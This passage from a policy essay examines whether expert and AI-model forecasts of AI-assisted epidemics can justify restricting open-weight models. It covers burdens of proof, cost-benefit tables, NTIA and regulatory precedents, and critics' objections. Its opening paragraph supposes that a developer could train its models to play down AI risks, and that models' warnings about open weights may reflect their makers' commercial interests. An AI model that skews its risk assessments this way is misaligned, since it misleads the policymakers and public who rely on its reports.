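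It is less clear how models judge the risks of systems like themselves. A developer could train its models to play down the danger, deliberately or not. Yet Opus 5's estimate of 1.5% is far below the 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades that the institute attributes to Dario Amodei, who runs the company that made it. Forecasts about open release raise a potential commercial conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models that compete with open-weight ones. Warnings about open weights from their models therefore deserve extra scrutiny. Kauk found no sign that open-weight and closed models answered his question differently, which is mildly reassuring. But 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe and almost none named malicious use, so we can learn little from his results about how models judge misuse.

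### What cheap forecasts are good for

Astral Codex Ten says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Kauk made all 3,330 of his requests to AI models in one day. Fast, cheap forecasts are particularly useful for questions about open release, because the baseline changes whenever a developer publishes new weights. AI forecasters could answer the coin-toss question for every major release, and could work through all eight combinations of the three safeguards that the 2025 study tested as a package. Organisers could then take the most surprising answers to a human panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues for combining superforecasters with AI. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is also consistent with the evidence.

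AI forecasters might also see information that developers would not show to a panel of 46 people. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that an outside body build AI evaluators with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. These evaluators would forecast specific dangerous events, such as a biological disaster after a model's deployment, one to twelve months ahead.

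The next laboratory trial with novices would be a fairer test of AI forecasters than elections or share prices. If the AI forecasters predicted the success rates before the results were published, they could not copy the answers, and the organisers could compare them with human forecasters on a question relevant to biological risk. For the last trial, the median human forecast was about five times the actual success rate of novices using AI models, so AI forecasters could do better without being very accurate.

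## Can such judgments meet a burden of proof for policy?

Governments and developers have to decide about open-weight models before anyone can know whether the feared harms will happen. Whether forecasts are enough to justify those decisions depends on two rules. The burden of proof determines who has to make the case, such as the government that wants to restrict a release or the developer that wants to publish the weights. The standard of proof determines how strong the case has to be. The published forecasts cannot show that a particular release would cause harm. They can justify cheap or temporary precautions, but whether they justify a ban depends on which forecasters one believes.

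### The burden and the standard

A call for "evidence-based" rules on open models could mean any of three arrangements for who must prove what, and to what standard. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claimant usually only needs to show that the claim is more likely true than not. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that a new design is safe before it carries passengers.

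Active Site's laboratory trial shows how much it matters which side has the burden of proof, because neither side could meet it with the trial's results. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI models to the rate without them ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A government required to show that the models helped would fail because the interval includes 1, which means no effect. Developers required to show that the models did not double the success rate would also fail because the interval includes 2.

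Vaccaro and colleagues say that researchers who claim a model is safe should run an equivalence test. The researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the data rule out an effect of that size. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that would matter. Active Site's entire interval lies below five, so the developers would have met their burden by that standard. But a model that tripled the number of successful novices could also pass, and a government might not consider that safe.

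Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to detect the smallest effect of concern at least 95% of the time. Active Site's trial was far too small to detect a doubling that reliably.

Decision theory can be used to derive a standard of proof from the harm done by each kind of error. If a needless restriction does harm A and a missed danger does harm B, then restricting a model has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds A/(A + B). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 5% if a missed danger is 19 times as harmful. Two people who agree that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous can therefore disagree about releasing it because they weigh the two harms differently.

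The harm from a mistaken decision depends on whether anyone can correct it. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A government that wrongly delays a release by six months deprives people of six months' use, while the effects of wrongly allowing a release last as long as people keep copies. So a government needs less evidence to justify a short delay than a permanent ban.

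### Demonstrated marginal harm

The strictest standard requires evidence that open release itself adds harm. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, came close to applying this standard in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA considered only marginal risk, meaning risk beyond a baseline that included closed models, and found the evidence insufficient to determine whether restrictions were warranted. The law firm Akin Gump, in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes the conclusion that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights".

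That conclusion put the burden on those who wanted restrictions. But NTIA acknowledged that it could offer little insight into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models take to match closed ones, develop benchmarks and keep enough experts on staff to interpret the results. If the evidence became worrying, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures.

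The forecasts published since then do not meet NTIA's standard, because they are predictions and few concern open release itself. NTIA doubted that better forecasts of capability would be enough. Nextgov quotes it as saying that, even if officials could predict models' performance perfectly, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models comes closer to the standard, but it measured the models' abilities, not harm.

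The standard works poorly for rare catastrophes. If only an actual attack counts as proof, the proof will arrive after people have copied the model and a restriction can no longer recall it. A more workable standard would accept evidence that the model increases what novices can do, which a trial can measure before release.

The United States now supports open weights more firmly than NTIA did. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that a planned framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models' cybersecurity risks would not cover open-weight models. It cited three unnamed people, and the White House had not published the framework. *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirmed in November that the administration had told leading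 developers over the summer that it would not put open-weight models through the voluntary tests. A White House official described the policy as "strong support".

This arrangement keeps the burden on those who want restrictions and also makes it harder for them to gather evidence. The government still tests some open-weight models. Its testing body and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3 after the model's release in July, but a test after release cannot inform the decision to release.

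The restrictions Washington is discussing concern China more than biological weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have considered making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Two Republican House committee chairs want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Neither measure would stop an attacker from downloading those models.

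Companies in the industry also disagree about the burden of proof. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight tools, and Microsoft, Palantir and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it too. Anthropic declined to sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "sufficiently capable" models could use public information to help spread infectious diseases. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so each position matches a commercial interest. Neither phrase specifies what evidence would show that a restriction is no longer premature or that a model has become capable enough.

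The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving developers part of the burden of proof. AI companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. Someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

### Expected costs and benefits

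A cost-benefit test compares the expected harm with the cost of preventing it, so even a small probability of harm can justify action without proof that the harm will occur. Righetti provides the most detailed figures. He expects AI to add 12,000 deaths a year if it passes his two tests. At his value of $8.75 million per life, that is a loss of about $105 billion a year, which he rounds to $100 billion.

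His estimates also have very wide intervals. The next table repeats the calculation at both ends of these intervals and compares the results with three hypothetical restrictions, each assumed to remove all of the added risk.

| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year without such AI | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with it | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
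| Added deaths a year | about 1,050 | 12,000 | 270,000 |
| Value of preventing them | $9 billion | $105 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Is a restriction costing $5 billion a year worth it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is one costing $50 billion? | no | yes | yes |
| Is one costing $500 billion? | no | no | yes |

Subtracting the ends of the ranges gives only a rough estimate, because the two low figures may not occur together. Righetti's own range for the added cost, $10 billion to $1 trillion, gives the same answers in the last three rows.

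The true value within the interval affects the decisions about the two more expensive restrictions, but not the cheapest one. If a government uses the mean instead of the median, the added deaths are valued at more than $400 billion a year, which is enough to justify the $50 billion restriction and nearly enough to justify the $500 billion one.

Somebody also has to estimate how much good a restriction would prevent. *Propaganda or Science*, a forum post criticising the case for banning open models, argues that a serious policy paper must compare the added risk with the good that open models would do. It points out that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, so if open AI sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm of a hundred such attacks. This is a fair point about attacks of that size, but an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, the average in Righetti's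 model, would kill as many as 500,000 of them.

Some benefits of open models are hard to price. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny of models, cheaper research, private use on a company's own computers and a wider distribution of power over AI. A hosted model can provide some of the privacy through contracts about data, but it does very little to distribute power. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out anything without a market price would favour restrictions too often.

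Righetti's scenarios differ in what AI can do, not in whether its weights are open, so his estimate of 12,000 expected deaths a year is also not the marginal risk of a single release. If a release came four months before a rival's, and hosted models gave attackers no help, it would add about a third of the annual figure, or 4,000 expected deaths. The ends of the interval would give about 350 and 90,000.

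A shorter lead over rivals reduces both the harm a restriction prevents and the benefits it denies users. If a rival would release an equally good open model in four months, blocking this one deprives users of only four months' use. The ratio of harm prevented to benefits lost may hardly change, so a restriction that was worthwhile with a one-year lead may still be worthwhile with a four-month lead. The lag between developers therefore matters less to a cost-benefit test than to a rule that forbids any release above a fixed amount of harm.

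### A fixed threshold

Righetti also compares his results with a fixed threshold from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. He concludes that AI that passes his two tests would meet this threshold.

Righetti's central estimate of 12,000 deaths a year meets the condition on deaths in the OpenAI definition he quotes. His central estimate of $105 billion does not quite meet the condition on economic damage, which is hundreds of billions of dollars, although his summary gives the threshold as $100 billion. The $105 billion is also the value of lives saved, which is a different quantity from economic damage. On an ordinary reading, neither condition is met at the low end of his interval, about 1,050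 deaths and $9 billion, but both are met at the high end.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm but not its probability. Righetti's model counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, so all of them would be severe under that definition, including those that could happen today without help from AI. By comparing expected deaths with the definition, he treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths. That is reasonable, but a developer could accept the definition without accepting this choice. In the same model, AI that could also help discover new viruses would raise the total to 52,000 expected deaths a year, with an interval from about 4,000 to 985,000.

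A government could instead set a ceiling on the annual probability of a large epidemic. But the quartiles in the survey by Parry and colleagues were 0.005% and 1%, so at least a quarter of the panel's forecasts would fall on each side of any ceiling between those figures. The ceiling would also have to apply to the risk that a release adds, because total risk is a poor test of a release. If the ceiling on total risk were 0.1%, the median forecast of 0.3% would already exceed it, partly because of laboratory accidents that no rule about AI could prevent.

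Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework, written by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sets no numerical threshold either. Under it, the developer should weigh the model's abilities, who could use it and in what setting, and then judge whether society could withstand the resulting risk. A model might therefore become acceptable once governments had improved the screening of DNA orders. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot monitor or block users.

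The judgement places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or only to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated the model first, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Under this scheme, the developer has the burden of proof and also judges whether that burden has been met.

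Some prohibitions do not depend on estimates of probability. Jackson and colleagues observe that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat certain risks as intolerable rather than trying to manage them. Those treaties ban objects whose main purpose is to injure people, whereas most people use open models for ordinary work. A comparable ban for AI would therefore have to specify an ability, such as matching the best virology team on the Virology Capabilities Test. Forecasters would help to set that threshold once, and testers could then apply it to each new model without convening another panel.

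Experience with that test is a reason for caution. A government that had set its threshold at that score might have required closed weights because of the 2025 panel's forecasts, which the later panel's answers did not support.

### Where regulators have relied on expert judgement

Regulators have used expert elicitation for decisions with large consequences, and nuclear safety is the best-known case. Strong earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so instruments there have recorded too few for scientists to calculate from the records alone how violently the ground might shake at a given reactor once in 10,000 years. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used panels of experts to estimate this hazard. Their average estimates differed greatly for many of the same sites, although their medians were closer.

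The disagreement led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry to sponsor the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which published guidance on method in 1997. The committee asked that each study represent the centre, body and range of the views that informed specialists would hold, without requiring the experts to agree. It separated the experts who argue for a particular model from those who evaluate all the models, added reviewers who follow the work throughout, and defined four levels of study for questions of increasing difficulty. Operators of American nuclear plants used this approach when they reassessed earthquake hazards after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

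In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published judgements it had elicited from 12 specialists on how much the death rate among American adults falls when the concentration of fine particles in the air falls by one microgram per cubic metre. Each specialist gave a full probability distribution, and their medians ran from roughly 0.7% to 1.6%. The agency showed what each expert's answer implied instead of relying on a single average. It estimated that its tighter limit on particles would bring benefits of about $9 billion to $75 billion a year, depending largely on the expert, at a cost of about $5 billion. The benefits exceeded the costs even on the lowest estimate, so nobody had to decide which expert was right. The law did not allow the EPA to consider costs when it chose the limit, so the experts' judgements informed only the analysis that accompanied the rule.

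Both cases had advantages that forecasts about open models lack. Seismologists can study small earthquakes and the traces of ancient ones, and the EPA's experts could draw on studies that followed the health of hundreds of thousands of people. The experts were extrapolating from related measurements, which is where Colson and Cooke expect elicitation to work best. Attackers, unlike faults, can choose when to act and react to a regulator's plans. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, and that this does not hold for general-purpose AI. The EPA experts' answers also varied less. Their highest median was little more than twice their lowest, while the upper quartile in the survey by Parry and colleagues was 200 times the lower.

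Closer precedents are less encouraging. Righetti notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism, and about accidents in virus research, even with similar models. Some of the specialists he cites think analysts should combine numbers with qualitative judgement because terrorist attacks are rare.

Granger Morgan, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has run many expert elicitations, gives general guidance on the method in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He argues that it should build on the best available research and be used only when that research leaves too much uncertainty for a timely decision. He warns against using it as a cheap substitute for research. He also advises caution about combining the judgments of experts who disagree over how the world works, since an analyst may learn more by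 working out what each view implies.

Under Morgan's guidance, organisers should not ask a panel how much a model helps novices in the laboratory if a trial could measure it in a few months. Elicitation is easier to defend for estimating how many people would attempt an attack, because no experiment can measure that, but this is also the question on which anyone's expertise is most doubtful.

### What the critics say

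Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most general objection in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events, and astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory. When neither is possible, a forecaster can offer a personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past events, no adequate theory and no way to establish such a record for human extinction caused by AI. They conclude that the published figures make guesses look precise.

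They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and should not rely on contested beliefs that reasonable people reject. A citizen who doubts the 1.5% forecast can learn who gave it and what they said, but has no body of data to check it against comparable to the health studies behind a limit on air pollution.

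Their essay is about extinction. Forecasts of epidemics have somewhat better evidence behind them, because records of natural epidemics help to estimate deaths, and records of attacks and laboratory accidents give at least a rough starting point. But the objection about track records applies almost unchanged, since it could take nearly two centuries of outcomes to tell a forecast of 0.3% from one of 1.5%.

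Other critics question the evidence that forecasters use. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, judged research on AI and biological risk to be at an early stage and often speculative. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks. One had no comparison group. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, found that chatbots gave no statistically significant help. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" in the fourth but did not give the number of participants. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, took part in three of the four studies. Peppin and colleagues also found no study connecting access to information with the later steps of an attack.

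Newer evidence weakens part of this case. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a large uplift on written biology problems, though Active Site's trial found no comparable effect in the laboratory. Peppin and colleagues asked for an analysis of every step from intention to harm. Righetti has since provided one, but the evidence for most of the middle steps is weak. Peppin works for the AI company Cohere, and one of his co-authors works for Mistral AI. Both companies publish open-weight models, so they stood to benefit from the conclusion.

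*Propaganda or Science* traced every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from GovAI, where Righetti works, that warned against publishing the most capable models. Some citations led to statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see. The scientific ones ultimately rested on a student exercise that had no comparison group, which Peppin and colleagues also criticised. The post calls the result, weak evidence that looks strong, an "illusion of evidence".

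Forecasts can create the same false impression of independent support. Righetti took inputs from the 2025 survey and checked one of his scenarios against it. A government memo that cited the survey, his model and TIME's article would appear to have three sources, but much of their content would come from the same 46 experts.

The post also proposes two tests for any argument against open models. The models must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and a lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. If other obstacles account for 99.9% of the difficulty, the post argues, an open model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. This adds up the difficulty of each step, but the chance of success comes from multiplying the chances of passing each one. If only one would-be attacker in ten has the necessary knowledge, giving it to all of them could produce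 up to ten times as many successes, however hard the other steps are.

### Acting without a reliable number

One reply to the critics is that a government that refuses to estimate a probability still acts as though it had one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year and remove all the risk that AI adds. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $22 trillion at Righetti's value per life. If the government rejects the rule as too expensive, it acts as though AI adds less than a 1 in 2,200 chance of such an epidemic each year. Righetti's central estimate of the added probability, 0.9 percentage points, is about 20 times as high.

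Critics have two good answers. A government may reject the rule for reasons other than its expected cost, such as a principle that the state must justify restrictions on publishing. The same arithmetic can also support almost any measure if the imagined harm is large enough. If the epidemic killed 2.5 billion people, a one-in-two-million chance would justify the rule, and no panel can distinguish that probability from zero. The expected-cost argument is strongest where the probability needed to justify a measure is high enough that evidence can help show whether the risk reaches it.

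The required probability depends on the measure. The next table shows the smallest added risk that would justify each of three measures, again for an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths. The measures' costs and effects on risk are invented.

| Measure | Cost a year | Share of the added risk it removes | Smallest added annual probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing open-weight models before release | $50 million | 10% | 0.002% |
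| Staged release of the most capable ones | $2 billion | 30% | 0.03% |
| A ban on publishing their weights | $100 billion | 80% | 0.6% |

Righetti's estimate of 0.9 points would justify all three measures. His reviewers' median estimates rose by 0.5 points, which would justify testing and staged release but not the ban. A quarter of the later panel put the total risk from all causes at 0.005% or less. Their estimates would not justify staged release, and would justify testing only if AI accounted for about half of that risk or more. Different costs would change these thresholds, but a ban would still require a far higher probability than testing.

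Testing also produces information that can raise or lower the estimates behind a later decision. Righetti thinks the risk calls for action but not overreaction, and compares the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He suggests measures such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and giving access only to vetted users.

NTIA reached a similar position. It did not think the evidence was strong enough to justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to monitor open models. Uncertainty about the forecasts is a reason to be slow to ban models, but it makes testing them more useful. It is therefore hard to defend the current plan to leave open-weight models out of the voluntary reviews by pointing to that uncertainty. A better defence would be that the tests would delay American developers while Chinese ones carried on, or that officials could learn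 as much by testing models after release. The government could check both claims.

### What a study should disclose

Before a government relies on a forecasting study, officials should be able to find out what the question was, who answered it and how much the answers differed. The next table applies some basic requirements to the 2025 study by Williams and colleagues.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | The 2025 study |
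|---|---|---|
| The event, the period and the threshold | People may otherwise forecast different things | States 2028 and 100,000 deaths, but counts accidents and attacks together |
| The alternative to the policy | Marginal risk is a difference between two futures | Compares levels of AI ability, not open release with hosting |
| The effect of each measure separately | A government may adopt only one | Combines closed weights, jailbreak protection and order screening |
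| How the organisers chose the panel | People who study a danger may rate it higher | Describes the sources of recruits and their expertise |
| The spread of the answers and each person's own uncertainty | A median can hide a 200-fold disagreement | Leads with medians, and its intervals describe the median |
| Results on questions that now have answers | A record shows how far to trust similar forecasts | The institute reported that a model had passed the VCT years before most of the panel expected |

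The study does well on the composition of its panel and on reporting its own misses. It does badly on the two rows that matter most for open release, which are the alternative to the policy and the separate effect of each measure. A government could reasonably cite it as a reason to test models and screen DNA orders, but not as an estimate of what a ban on open weights would achieve.

Organisers should also choose between a median and a mean before they see the answers. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that government AI institutes keep a secure register where researchers record their plans for uplift studies before they collect data, and that independent reviewers check the methods. The same register could hold plans for elicitations.

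Full publication isn't always possible, because an expert's reasons for a high forecast might help an attacker, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament feared. Jackson and colleagues favour independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. Reviewers with security clearance could read the rationales while the public saw the anonymous probabilities. That would partly answer the complaint in *Propaganda or Science* about private evidence, since somebody outside the organisation would have checked the evidence.

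The 2025 study does not report how much each expert's forecast changed between the baseline and the VCT scenario. The institute already has this data, and publishing it would be an easy way to show whether most of the panel expected a rise or only part of it.
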